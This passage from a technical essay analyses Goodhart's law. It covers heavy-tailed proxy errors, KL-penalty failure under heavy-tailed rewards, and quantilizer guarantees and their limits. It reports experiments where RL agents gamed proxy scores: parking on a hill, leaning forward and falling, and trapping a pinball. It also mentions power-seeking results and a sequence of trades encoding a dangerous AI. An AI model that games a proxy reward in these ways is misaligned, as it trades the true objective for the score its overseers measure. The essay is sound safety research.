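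The curve can also have several peaks. The team produced one such curve by combining three heavy-tailed error distributions with different centers. A simpler case shows why. Suppose true values are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 and the error is always 0 or 1. A score of 0.4 must then come from a true value of 0.4 with no error, a score of 0.7 from a true value of −0.3 with an error of 1, and a score of 1.4 from a true value of 0.4 with an error of 1.

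### What happens in the limit

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, asked what very strong selection achieves when the error is independent of the true value. They looked at 𝔼[V | U ≥ t], the average true value from picking at random among actions that score at least t. This is the curve 𝔼[V | U = u] averaged over all scores u ≥ t, weighted by how often each score occurs.

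Their main theorem, which they prove in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical follow-up, assumes that V and E are independent and that V has a finite mean. It also has two conditions on the tails:

- The error is subexponential, which means that for two independent errors E₁ and E₂, P(E₁ + E₂ > x)/P(E > x) approaches 2 as x grows. When two such errors have a huge sum, almost always just one of them is huge. Power laws and log-normal distributions qualify, and so do tails like exp(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1.
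- The tail of V is lighter by more than a linear factor, so that t^p × P(V > t)/P(E > t) approaches 0 for some p > 1.

Then 𝔼[V | U ≥ t] approaches 𝔼[V] as t grows, so in the limit the selected actions are on average no better than actions picked without looking at the score. Thomas and Kwa call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it means only that selection gains nothing.

The proof divides the possible true values behind a score above t into four ranges, and only the central one matters in the limit. Very negative values are rare and would need an even larger error. For values near the center, the tail of the error is so flat that a score above t is about equally likely whichever value is the true one, so their relative probabilities stay close to those in the prior. Intermediate values require both the value and the error to be moderately large, which is much less likely than one enormous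 error. Values close to t are too rare, because V has a lighter tail than the error.

The opposite result needs errors whose tails are lighter than exponential, in the sense that P(E > t + 1)/P(E > t) approaches 0. If V has a finite mean and no upper limit, 𝔼[V | U ≥ t] then grows without bound. For any number c, an action worth less than c needs an error above t − c to reach a score of t, while an action worth more than c + 1 needs only an error above t − c − 1. As t grows, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare compared with the smaller one, so nearly all the selected actions are worth more than c. Exponential tails fall between the two theorems and give the plateau at 1.41.

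Bayesian statisticians sometimes choose heavy-tailed error models so that extreme observations lose their influence, a property called posterior robustness. *Outlier-Robust Bayesian Multivariate Analysis with Correlation-Intact Sandwich Mixture* (2025) defines this to mean that, as the outliers become more extreme, the posterior converges to the one computed without them. In regression models where the scale of the errors is also unknown, this takes extremely heavy tails. *A Simple Proof of Posterior Robustness* (2023) gives the requirement as an error density that falls only about as fast as 1/|z|, apart from logarithmic factors. Heavy-tailed errors can therefore make strong selection useless to a proxy maximizer while protecting a posterior maximizer, which ignores the extreme score and falls back on its prior.

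El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached similar conclusions by a different method, examining how the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring actions changes as selection becomes stricter. With normal values and errors, the correlation fades extremely slowly and the average true value keeps rising. With true values uniform between 0 and 1 and exponential errors, the correlation drops to exactly zero beyond some threshold, so further selection neither helps nor hurts. With power-law errors, the correlation becomes negative, and the average true value first rises and then falls sharply to what it would have been without selection.

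They explain the negative correlation with a property of power laws. When a power-law error exceeds a large value, it does so on average by an amount proportional to that value. A worse action needs a larger error to reach the threshold, so on average it also overshoots the threshold by more. Among the actions that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

If the true values also follow a power law, the highest scores are an excellent guide to true value when the true values have the heavier tail, and a misleading one when the errors have a much heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried log-normal errors numerically and saw the average true value rise, fall and rise again as the score increased, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it can't last. Log-normal errors are subexponential and the true values in that example are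 bounded, so by Thomas and Kwa's theorem the average must eventually return to the prior mean.

### Limiting selection when the score is heavy-tailed

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually penalize it for moving away from the original model. They commonly measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old one's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, because some new model then has an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

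Suppose an output scores above t with probability t⁻³. A new policy moves just enough probability to make scores above a million occur once in 100,000 outputs. This raises the average score by more than 10, and the whole increase can be error, even though the KL divergence from the old policy is only about 0.0003.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to outcomes that have become many times more likely. In the same example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 18. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence does bound the average reward when the tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to a change of scale, for some θ > 0. The exponent θ plays the same role as the shape parameter β in the numerical study.

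They also show that the highest of n scores can grow no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), a rate that Weibull distributions, a family with such tails, reach. Going from ten options to 1,000 triples log n, which multiplies this rate by 3 for exponential tails, by 9 for θ = 1/2, and by only about 1.7 for normal tails. The factor for normal tails is consistent with the slow growth of the optimizer's curse in the first section. The bound shows that the error can't raise the score arbitrarily far, but it doesn't show that the selected actions are good.

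### When errors depend on true values

If the error is independent of the true value, selecting actions that score above a threshold is never worse on average than picking at random. For any fixed error e, U ≥ t means V ≥ t − e, and removing the actions with the lowest true values can't lower the average true value of those that remain.

Thomas and Kwa doubt that independence holds in practice. They expect complicated plans to have larger effects, good or bad, and to be harder to evaluate. A reviewer of their post objects that proxy error is nothing like independent noise, because proxies typically work in ordinary situations and fail elsewhere. The first section calls this extremal Goodhart. For instance, smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world where lifeless replicas far outnumber people.

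Light tails no longer guarantee success once errors depend on true values. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are N(0, 1). Actions worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other actions have no error. The errors average zero at every true value, but nearly all very high scores come from mediocre actions with large positive errors. The paper gives the limit of 𝔼[V | U ≥ t] as 0, but it should be 1, since the noisy actions worth almost 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. The example still shows that dependence matters, because the average would rise without limit if the errors were independent of true values.

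Selection can also do harm. In a construction by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, true values have no lower limit, and errors have mean zero and the same variance at every true value. The errors follow power laws whose tails get slightly heavier as the true value gets worse, which is enough to send the average true value of the selected actions to minus infinity.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this work to two cases where true value and error are dependent. In the first, they are jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. For large m, 𝔼[V | U > m] is approximately m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The factor multiplying m is positive if true values vary more than errors, as the paper's lemma assumes. Without that assumption, it can be negative. For example, it is −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so actions with higher scores are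 worse on average even though every distribution is normal.

In their second case, true values are exponential with a mean of 1, and the largest errors go to the actions with the lowest true values. The errors as a whole follow a power law, and the average true value of the selected actions falls to 0, the lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which seems to contradict the earlier results. But this doesn't show that lighter tails are worse in general, because the parameter that makes the tail lighter in this model also changes how errors depend on true values.

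A posterior maximizer can still calculate the curve when error depends on true value, provided it knows the density of errors among actions of each true value v. It replaces f_E(u − v) in the formula with that density.

### Turning down the highest scores

A small change to the normal model can make a posterior maximizer reject the actions with the highest scores. In the changed model, true values are N(0, 1), and the error has a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of actions and 10 for the other 1%. Both kinds of error are normal with mean zero and independent of the true value. The noisy kind is much rarer than in the previous section's mix of evaluations, but as before, the agent knows all this and can't tell which kind of error a particular score contains.

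Scores with the usual error have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and scores with the large error have a variance of 1 + 100 = 101. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a score of u contains the large kind of error are

(0.01/0.99) × √(2/101) × exp[u²(1/4 − 1/202)] ≈ 0.00142 × exp(0.245u²).

If p is the corresponding probability, the posterior mean combines the two normal formulas:

𝔼[V | U = u] = (1 − p) × u/2 + p × u/101.

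| Score u | Probability of the large kind of error | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.48 |
| 4 | 6.7% | 1.87 |
| 4.3 | 12% | 1.90 |
| 5 | 39% | 1.53 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.34 |
| 7.5 | 99.9% | 0.08 |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 0.20 |

Up to a score of about 3, the agent estimates the true value at about half the score, as it would without the rare errors. The estimate peaks at a score of about 4.3 and has fallen by more than four fifths by a score of 6.

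After reaching its minimum near 7.5, the curve rises very slowly along u/101. This mixture is technically light-tailed, so the theorem for light tails applies and the curve eventually grows without limit. But it returns to 1.90 only at a score of about 192, which is 19 standard deviations out even for scores with the large error. Nobody will ever see a score that high, whereas the collapse happens at scores that do occur, so the limit theorems are a poor guide to this example.

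Suppose the agent has 1,000 actions to choose from. About ten of them have the large kind of error, and one of these will usually have the highest score, typically around 15. A proxy maximizer picks that action, whose expected true value is about 0.15. A posterior maximizer picks the action with the highest posterior mean. On average, about two of the 1,000 actions score between 4 and 4.6, where the posterior mean is at least 1.84, so it will usually find one.

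The posterior maximizer usually picks the action whose score is nearest the peak, but there are exceptions because the curve is steeper above the peak than below it. A score of 3.8 has a posterior mean of 1.81, while a score of 4.8, equally far from the peak at 4.3, has one of 1.72. The choice involves no randomness, so an agent offered scores of 4, 6 and 20 takes the 4 every time. Its moderation follows entirely from the error model, without any instruction to be cautious or to limit how hard it selects. An agent that left the rare errors out of its model would halve every score and take the 20.

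The peak's position depends mainly on how often the large errors occur. If they affect 10% of actions, the peak moves down to about 3.3, and if they affect 0.1%, it moves up to about 5.1. Their size matters less, since changing their standard deviation from 10 to 3 or 30 leaves the peak between 4.4 and 4.7.

The frequency of large errors is also hard to estimate when it is low. Suppose a designer checks the true values of 100 randomly chosen actions. If 1% of actions have a large error, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of them. If 0.1% do, the chance is 90%. A sample with no large errors is therefore only weak evidence for the lower frequency, even though the two frequencies put the peak in quite different places. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list inferring the error's tail from a sample as an open problem. They add that the available samples are often biased and that it is hard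 to tell whether the errors are independent of the true values.

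## What a quantilizer guarantees when only the average error is known

A designer who can't tell how common large errors are may still have good reason to think that an action drawn from the base distribution D does little harm on average beyond what its score reflects, perhaps because people have taken such actions for years without much harm. This average is enough to set a lower limit on the expected true value of a quantilizer's action.

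### The definition and a way to compute it

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, so that V(a) = U(a) − c(a). The standard setup assumes c(a) ≥ 0, so an action's score is never lower than its true value. The average-cost bound is 𝔼_D[c] ≤ k, where 𝔼_D is the average over actions drawn from D.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition of the quantilizer. Rank the actions by U and go down the list from the top until the actions passed have a total probability of at least q under D. The last action reached is the cutoff. A q-quantilizer takes action a with probability Q(a), where

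- Q(a) = D(a)/q if a ranks above the cutoff,
- Q(a) = 0 if a ranks below it,
- the cutoff action gets whatever probability is left.

When q = 1, the agent samples its actions from D. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero probability under D.

An agent can do this by sampling. It draws 1,000 actions from D, scores them, keeps the best 200 and picks one of those at random. This only approximates a 0.2-quantilizer, because the cutoff varies from sample to sample, but it keeps the property that matters. Action a turns up 1,000 × D(a) times on average, and each appearance has at most a 1 in 200 chance of being the pick, so the agent takes a at most five times as often as D does. (Best-of-n sampling, which takes the top one of n draws, likewise makes no action more than n times as likely.)

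*Quantilization*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Sampling is easy enough for a single decision, but finding a D whose average cost someone can vouch for is much harder.

### The limit on expected cost

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. Above the cutoff the ratio is exactly 1/q, and below it the ratio is zero. At the cutoff it can't exceed 1/q, because the actions down to and including the cutoff have a total probability of at least q under D. Since costs are never negative,

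𝔼_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a) = 𝔼_D[c]/q ≤ k/q.

The quantilizer's expected true value is therefore at least 𝔼_Q[U] − k/q. According to MIRI, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of D, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most a hundred times that of D. The bound also applies to probabilities. If c is 1 for actions that cause a particular accident and 0 for all others, a 0.1-quantilizer causes the accident at most ten times as often as D.

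An agent that always takes the same action has much weaker protection. If D takes that action with probability p, the action's hidden cost could be as high as k/p, because it would then contribute p × k/p = k to the average. The agent would incur that cost every time. If actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, D gives each exact action a probability of zero, so k doesn't limit the cost of any single action.

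Rewarding imitation as well as the score does not solve this. Carey points out that many algorithms maximize a weighted sum of the score and a bonus for resembling the demonstrations. If such an algorithm picks a single action from a continuous range, its worst case is as bad as a maximizer's. A posterior maximizer also picks a single action, so any protection has to come from its error model.

### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

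Taylor proved that quantilizers are optimal for a designer who knows only D, k and the scores. For any strategy S, let t be the largest value of S(a)/D(a) over all actions a. In the worst case, the action with this ratio carries all of the hidden cost, so the average hidden cost is k under D and t × k under S. If S takes an action that D never takes, t is infinite and there is no guarantee, because that action's hidden cost could be any size without affecting D's average.

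The worst-case cost thus depends on S only through t. Among strategies with the same t, the one with the highest expected score gives the best-scoring actions t times their usual probability and continues down the ranking until the total probability reaches 1. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. Every strategy therefore has a quantilizer with the same worst-case cost and at least as high an expected score.

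The proof also shows why a quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions, which the posterior maximizer in the last section rejected. The bound on average cost gives no reason to suspect those actions more than others. Dropping them would lower the expected score, and the worst-case cost would fall on other actions instead. A designer who believes the score becomes less reliable near the top has information about the errors that k doesn't contain, and she may do better by also excluding the highest-scoring actions.

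Taylor also presented quantilizers as a defense against Goodhart's law. In this version, U is an estimate of the true value V, and |U − V| averages at most k over D. The agent maximizes the expected V it can guarantee under this bound. U can now be too low for some actions, but this doesn't change the result because the worst case has no underestimates. The best policy is again a quantilizer, unless its guarantee is worse than doing nothing, in which case the agent should do nothing. This covers extremal Goodhart, because U can be very wrong in some region as long as D gives that region little probability.

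Picking at random improves a guarantee because the states where the observed reward is wrong may be exactly the ones a maximizer prefers. Tom Everitt and colleagues discuss this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents that face a few such states. They write that randomizing would achieve nothing if those states were scattered at random.

### Choosing q

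Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 10 under D, and k = 0.2. The top fraction q then has an average score of 10 − 5q, so the guaranteed value is 10 − 5q − 0.2/q.

| q | Expected score | Worst-case expected cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitating D) | 5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 20 | −10.05 |
| 0.001 (the top one of 1,000 equally likely actions) | about 10 | 200 | about −190 |

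The best choice is q = 0.2, which guarantees 8, the same as the cutoff score. In the worst case, the actions above the cutoff already carry all of D's hidden cost, so lowering the cutoff a little adds actions without adding cost. This raises the guaranteed average as long as the added actions score above it. The designer should therefore lower the cutoff until its score equals the guaranteed average. If the cutoff score is still higher at the bottom of the ranking, she should imitate D. In this example, imitation becomes the best choice once k reaches 5.

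A moderate mistake about k does limited damage. If k is really 0.8, the 0.2-quantilizer guarantees 5, while the best choice for that k, q = 0.4, guarantees 6.

The guarantee describes the worst case, and the quantilizer may do better. If every action is overestimated by 0.2, the quantilizer gets 8.8 on average and a maximizer gets 9.8, so the quantilizer gives up a point for protection it didn't need. If the top action of 1,000 is overestimated by 200 and the others are estimated correctly, a maximizer gets −190 every time. The quantilizer gets −190 once in 200 decisions and about 9 otherwise, for an average of 8. This is poor protection if one such outcome is irrecoverable, since D would have produced it only once in 1,000 decisions.

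The right rule depends on which average is known. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes a limit on the average squared error under D. The worst-case loss of a strategy S then depends on the average of S(a)/D(a) over the actions S takes, rather than on the maximum of S(a)/D(a). The paper proves that no method can do fundamentally better than this average allows, and that a method that penalizes this average achieves the best possible rate.

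Suppose the root-mean-square error in the uniform example is at most 0.2, which is a stronger assumption than k = 0.2. The best quantilizer then has q ≈ 0.07 and guarantees about 8.89. It is no longer the optimal strategy, but the optimal one, whose ratio to D rises linearly above a cutoff, guarantees only slightly more, about 8.94.

Reinforcement learning also uses ratio limits, but for a different reason. *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps each action's probability within fixed multiples of its probability under the previous policy, so that each round of training improves on the last. If the lower multiple were zero and the upper one 1/q, this would be the quantilizer's constraint. However, the paper guarantees improvement only in the reward used in training, so it offers no protection if that reward is wrong.

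### When actions can be better than they score

Carey asked what happens if the score can also understate true value. Let h(a) = V(a) − U(a) be an action's hidden value, which is negative for a hidden cost and positive for a hidden benefit. The designer knows only that h averages at least −k over D. Carey found that the best strategy depends on whether hidden value has an upper limit, a lower limit or neither.

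If h can't exceed some B, quantilization still gives the best guarantee, but the guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)B/q because benefits among the low-scoring actions can offset greater harm among the high-scoring ones in D's average. In the uniform example with B = 0.6, the best q rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the guarantee drops from 8 to 6.6. When B is at least 4.8, the best q is 1, which means just imitating D.

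Now suppose that h can't fall below −L but has no upper limit. An action that the quantilizer never takes could have an enormous hidden benefit, enough to offset a cost of L on every action it does take. The quantilizer is then sure only of its expected score minus L, and a maximizer is sure of the top score minus L, which is more. With L = 3, maximizing guarantees 7 in the example, the 0.2-quantilizer 6 and imitation 4.8. With L = 10, the figures are 0, −1 and 4.8. The designer should maximize if L is below 5.2 and imitate if it is above. (Carey's theorem, as worded, says that no strategy can be sure of more than either figure, which can't be right, since the maximizer's 7 exceeds the imitator's 4.8. The proof shows that none can beat the larger of the two.)

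If hidden value has no limit in either direction, only imitating D has any guarantee. Every other strategy takes some actions more often than D and others less often, and under D, large harms from the first group can cancel out large benefits from the second. For instance, the fifth of D's actions that score above 8 might each have a hidden harm of 1,000, and the rest a hidden benefit of 250. These average to zero under D, but the 0.2-quantilizer takes only actions that score above 8, so it loses 1,000 every time.

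Taylor's version also lets the score be too low, but it still recommends a quantilizer despite these results because its k is defined differently. It limits the average size of the errors, so benefits can't offset costs, whereas Carey's k limits only the net average. The k/q proof works however large the benefits are, provided k is calculated by counting only overstatements as costs and setting the cost of every other action to zero. A designer who claims to know k should therefore check whether her figure is the average harm or the average harm minus the average benefit.

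The distinction matters most for actions with large consequences that nobody foresees. In its announcement of Taylor's paper, MIRI says that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions under D tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Small human choices may be like this if their effects spread widely. These good and bad effects may roughly cancel across everything people do, but a quantilizer could keep the bad ones and lose the good ones.

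### Early experiments

The published tests of quantilizers are small and fairly old. Everitt and colleagues used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent almost all its time on the false tile and received a true reward of about 0.03 or less. The quantilizer picked at random among the tiles whose observed reward passed a threshold, and stayed there. With the loosest threshold, it averaged 0.38, 0.59 and 0.74 for one, two and four goal tiles. With the strictest threshold and one goal tile, it averaged only 0.05, although an even draw between the goal tile and the false one would have given 0.45. As expected, results also varied a lot between runs, since each run depended on a single draw.

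Carey's 2019 experiments used human demonstrations in three games, each with a proxy that a player can exploit:

| Game | Demonstrations | Proxy score | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, in which a car must climb out of a valley | 901 | How far right the car is | How quickly it reaches the finish |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | 3,835 | How far it leans forward | How long and how far it hops |
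| Video Pinball, an Atari game | 380 | Points | Points, less a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy their moves. q ranged from 0.5 down to 0.01, though the methods section gives a narrower range. The baselines were a network that copied all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

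The reinforcement learning agents got high proxy scores but poor true performance. The car parked on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents in every game, even in Mountain Car and Hopper, where hidden value has no limit in either direction and the theory gives no guarantee.

Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer performed substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with a larger q hardly improved on the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where quantilization has a guarantee, because the only hidden value is the penalty. The paper's abstract says that quantilization “outperforms baselines on these tasks”, which is true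 of the maximizer baselines but not of imitation.

The theory allows a quantilizer to do worse than the imitator. Imitation is itself a quantilizer with q = 1, and it has the best guarantee when the gain in score from a smaller q is too small to offset the larger possible loss. Carey also names two sources of error that the theorems leave out. The agents had only a sample of D, and their networks copied the selected demonstrations imperfectly. A small q makes the first problem worse, since the top 1% of 901 demonstrations is only nine.

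The experiments used five training runs per agent and did not estimate k for any of the games, so they provide little evidence about the guarantee. They show that copying good demonstrations can avoid failures that occur with an ordinary maximizer, but the benefit over copying all the demonstrations is uncertain.

### What the designer still has to know

A quantilizer also needs a model. D encodes a judgment about which actions are acceptable, and k is a claim about errors. The proof requires that those errors be one-sided or that k count only overstatements. Without k, the designer has no guarantee and no principled way to choose q.

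But the quantilizer's guarantee doesn't depend on how errors vary between actions. An average cost of 0.2 could be 0.2 on every action, 20 on one in a hundred or 200 on one in a thousand, and the 0.2-quantilizer guarantees 8 in each case. Posterior maximization would require information about which case applies and which scores tend to go with the costly actions.

k may be no easier to learn, because rare and very large costs can dominate an average. If one action in 10,000 has a hidden cost of 2,000, that action contributes 0.2 to the average. To be 95% confident that such actions contribute no more than 0.2, a designer would need about 30,000 random draws from D without finding one. She would also need a reason to think that no action can have a cost above 2,000.

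A credible k is therefore most likely when D describes something many people already do, with consequences that have had time to appear. For example, thousands of operators who have run the same kind of plant for decades have already supplied many draws from D. It also helps if the agent's actions are reversible or confined to a small domain, since this limits the harm from a single mistake. Carey argues for trusting demonstrations because a teacher's behavior should show anything she left out of the reward. This is reasonable for an omission like "don't knock over the vase", but less convincing for harms that the demonstrators never notice.

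The record must also come from the distribution that the agent samples from. A developer usually can't get every sample from human demonstrators, so she trains a model to imitate them. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.1% to an action that no demonstrator would ever take. If that action scores well, a 0.01-quantilizer can take it 10% of the time, and even a spotless human record contains no evidence about how harmful the action is.

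Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this is worst in unprecedented situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator can't rule out simple behaviors in those situations just because it has never seen them, and getting nearly the maximum reward may be a simple behavior. More training data barely helps. Their theorem is about KL penalties, but the argument also applies to quantilizers, because they show that the imitator itself gives such behavior a probability of about 2^(−n), where n is the number of bits needed to describe the behavior and the event that triggers it. If q is smaller than that probability, the quantilizer's limit also permits the behavior. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

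A base distribution that nobody has reason to trust gives no protection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies several kinds of agents, including quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. It proves that for most utility functions such a quantilizer, despite its random draw, favors the larger of two sets of outcomes when the larger contains copies of the smaller. The paper connects this tendency with power-seeking, because an agent with more power can reach more outcomes.

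The guarantee also depends on the number of decisions. A single 0.2-quantilized decision makes each action at most five times as likely as under D, but ten such decisions can make a particular sequence 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, times as likely. If the costs of separate decisions add up, this larger factor does no harm, because the expected total cost is still at most 10 × k/q. That bound may not hold if the cost depends on the combination of actions.

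Taylor imagines a program that buys or sells one share every minute, where D is a coin flip. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the file as software. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under D, yet the trades together could encode a dangerous AI. To rule this out, the agent would have to quantilize once over complete plans, and the designer would need a k for whole sequences of actions.

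## When a posterior makes randomizing unnecessary

A quantilizer's random draw protects a designer who doesn't know which actions have hidden harms. A credible error model gives her some information about this, because she can use it to calculate a posterior mean for every action. If she trusts these means and wants the highest expected true value, a random draw can do no better than the action with the highest posterior mean, and may do worse.

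### The value of a lottery

Suppose the agent has seen all the scores, and let m(a) be the posterior mean of action a. A lottery S takes each action a with probability S(a). The draw is independent of the true values, so the fact that it picked a says nothing new about how good a is. The expected true value of the lottery is therefore

Σ S(a)m(a) ≤ max m(a),

because an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. The two sides are equal only if S puts all its probability on actions that share the top posterior mean. A lottery can tie with the best action but never beat it. This applies to a quantilizer with any q and any D, including one that ranks actions by m instead of by U.

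Statisticians have long known this, and *In Defense of Randomization* mentions it as a commonplace. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, gives a more general version. Randomizing can't help if the value of a mixture of two strategies is never above the weighted average of their separate values. Anyone who wants to show that it helps must therefore value some mixtures above that average.

Randomizing can't raise expected value above that of the best single action, but it can improve a quantilizer's guarantee. Suppose D takes each of two actions half of the time, both score 1, and the average hidden cost under D is at most k = 0.5. Either action could have a hidden cost of 1 if the other has none, so an agent that always takes the same action is guaranteed only 0. An agent that flips a fair coin has an average hidden cost of at most 0.5, so it is guaranteed 0.5 on average. The coin flip has no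 effect on expected value if the two posterior means are equal.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof uses four assumptions:

- The agent's posterior is right, or at least the designer is willing to act on it. Otherwise m is just another score.
- The designer judges a lottery by its expected value.
- The errors don't depend on how the agent chooses.
- The agent can find the action with the highest m.

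Ordinary risk aversion is compatible with judging lotteries by expected value. A designer who prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 0 or 10 can convert true values into utilities that grow more slowly at higher values, and the same proof then applies to expected utility. Other theories of risk do violate this rule, but not necessarily in a way that favors lotteries. Doody examines one of them in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*: risk-weighted expected utility, in which cautious people give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Under this theory, flipping a coin between two equally attractive options can be worse than taking either one.

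For example, suppose someone weights each improvement over the worst outcome by the square of its probability. An even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 to her, the same as a sure 0.25. If she flips a coin between these two options, she gets at least 0.25 with probability 3/4 and gets 1 with probability 1/4. The coin flip is worth 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75, or about 0.19.

The assumption about errors fails when someone exploits the agent's rule. Suppose an auditor has time to check one of two accounts, and a cheat can hide money in either. If the cheat learns that the auditor always checks the first account, he uses the second and she never catches him. If she flips a coin, she catches him half the time, even if he knows she is flipping it. The posterior means are not fixed here, because the value of checking an account depends on S. For this reason, Icard excludes such cases from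 the argument against randomizing. *In Defense of Randomization* has a similar case in which one person collects a sample and another makes a decision based on it. The second person maximizes her own expected utility by requiring the first to sample at random.

Flipping a coin to choose which account to audit works only because the cheat can't see how it lands, and the right odds depend on what he stands to gain from each account. Neither fact is a reason to quantilize, which here would mean drawing at random from the top tenth of what human auditors usually do. A designer who expects to be exploited needs a model of the exploiter, and the best way to randomize against him may be very different from quantilizing.

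Finding the highest m may also be too hard, since an agent that writes plans or programs can't list all its options. It can instead draw 1,000 candidates from D and compute their posterior means. The proof then applies to those candidates, so the agent should take the best one rather than a random one from the top hundred. Needing to sample in order to search doesn't show that the final choice should be random. Icard does accept lotteries when there is no more time to think and the best option found so far happens to involve one.

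Another of Icard's exceptions is limited memory. A driver will meet 35 stop signs. She can stop at each one or drive through it and risk a 10% chance of a fine of 20. Stopping K times costs 1.1^K in wear on the car, so each further stop costs more than the last. The best plan is to stop 32 times and drive through three times, for an expected cost of about 27.1. A driver who can't remember what she did at earlier signs can't follow this plan. If she always stops, she pays about 28.1, and if she never stops, she expects to pay 70. If she instead drives through each sign with a probability of 10%, she expects to pay about 27.4, which recovers most of the difference between always stopping and the best plan.

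Some designers also want randomness so that the agent learns by trying different things. This doesn't contradict the proof either, as long as m includes the value of what the agent would learn from an action. Icard points out that a Bayesian has a best plan for balancing learning against immediate reward and never needs to randomize to carry it out. Random exploration remains popular because computing that plan exactly is usually infeasible.

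### What quantilizing costs

The loss from an unnecessary draw can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, each equally likely under D, and both true values and errors are N(0, 1). The agent knows this, so it halves every score. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the posterior means have a standard deviation of about 0.71. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the posterior maximizer expects 3.24 × 0.71, or about 2.29.

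| Share of actions drawn from (q) | Expected true value | Largest increase in any action's probability over D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 1.87 | 100 times |
| 0.001 (the posterior maximizer) | 2.29 | 1,000 times |

A 0.1-quantilizer gives up almost half the available value because it picks at random from the top 100 actions and usually misses the best one. If the error model is right, the designer gets nothing in return, since the posterior estimate of 2.29 already corrects for choosing an action partly because its error was favorable.

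The quantilizer compares more favorably when some scores are much noisier than others. In the earlier example where 1% of the 1,000 actions had very noisy scores, a proxy maximizer gets about 0.15 and a posterior maximizer nearly 1.9. A 0.1-quantilizer gets about 1.2, because only four or five of the hundred actions it draws from have very noisy scores. The rare errors do it almost no harm, even though it has no information about them.

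A designer should compare the 1.2 with the 0.15 if they have no error model, and with the 1.9 if they do. Arguments about quantilization tend to go wrong when the two sides have different comparisons in mind.

### The belief that makes a quantilizer's draw acceptable

Under one pessimistic belief, a posterior maximizer would have no objection to the quantilizer's lottery. We can find this belief by treating the choice as a game. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) describes robust optimization as a game between a decision maker, who picks a distribution over actions, and an opponent, who picks the true objective from those that fit what is known.

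Here the imaginary opponent assigns a hidden cost to each action and must keep the average under D at or below k. He knows the agent's rule but can't see the draw. To make the agent's best available action as bad as possible, he should lower all the top-scoring actions to a common level t. He has no reason to spend anything on actions that score below t, or to push one action below the others. Write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The level t then solves

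𝔼_D[(U − t)₊] = k,

and the corrected value of an action is min(U, t), its score capped at t.

In the example where scores are uniform between 0 and 10 and k = 0.2, the left side is (10 − t)²/20, so t = 8. An action that scores 10 has a hidden cost of 2, one that scores 9 has a cost of 1, and those that score 8 or less have none. The best quantilizer also has a cutoff score of 8 and guarantees a value of 8. These values are equal because no action is worth more than 8 after subtracting its hidden cost, so no strategy can get more than 8 against these costs, and the 0.2-quantilizer gets at least 8 on average whatever the costs are.

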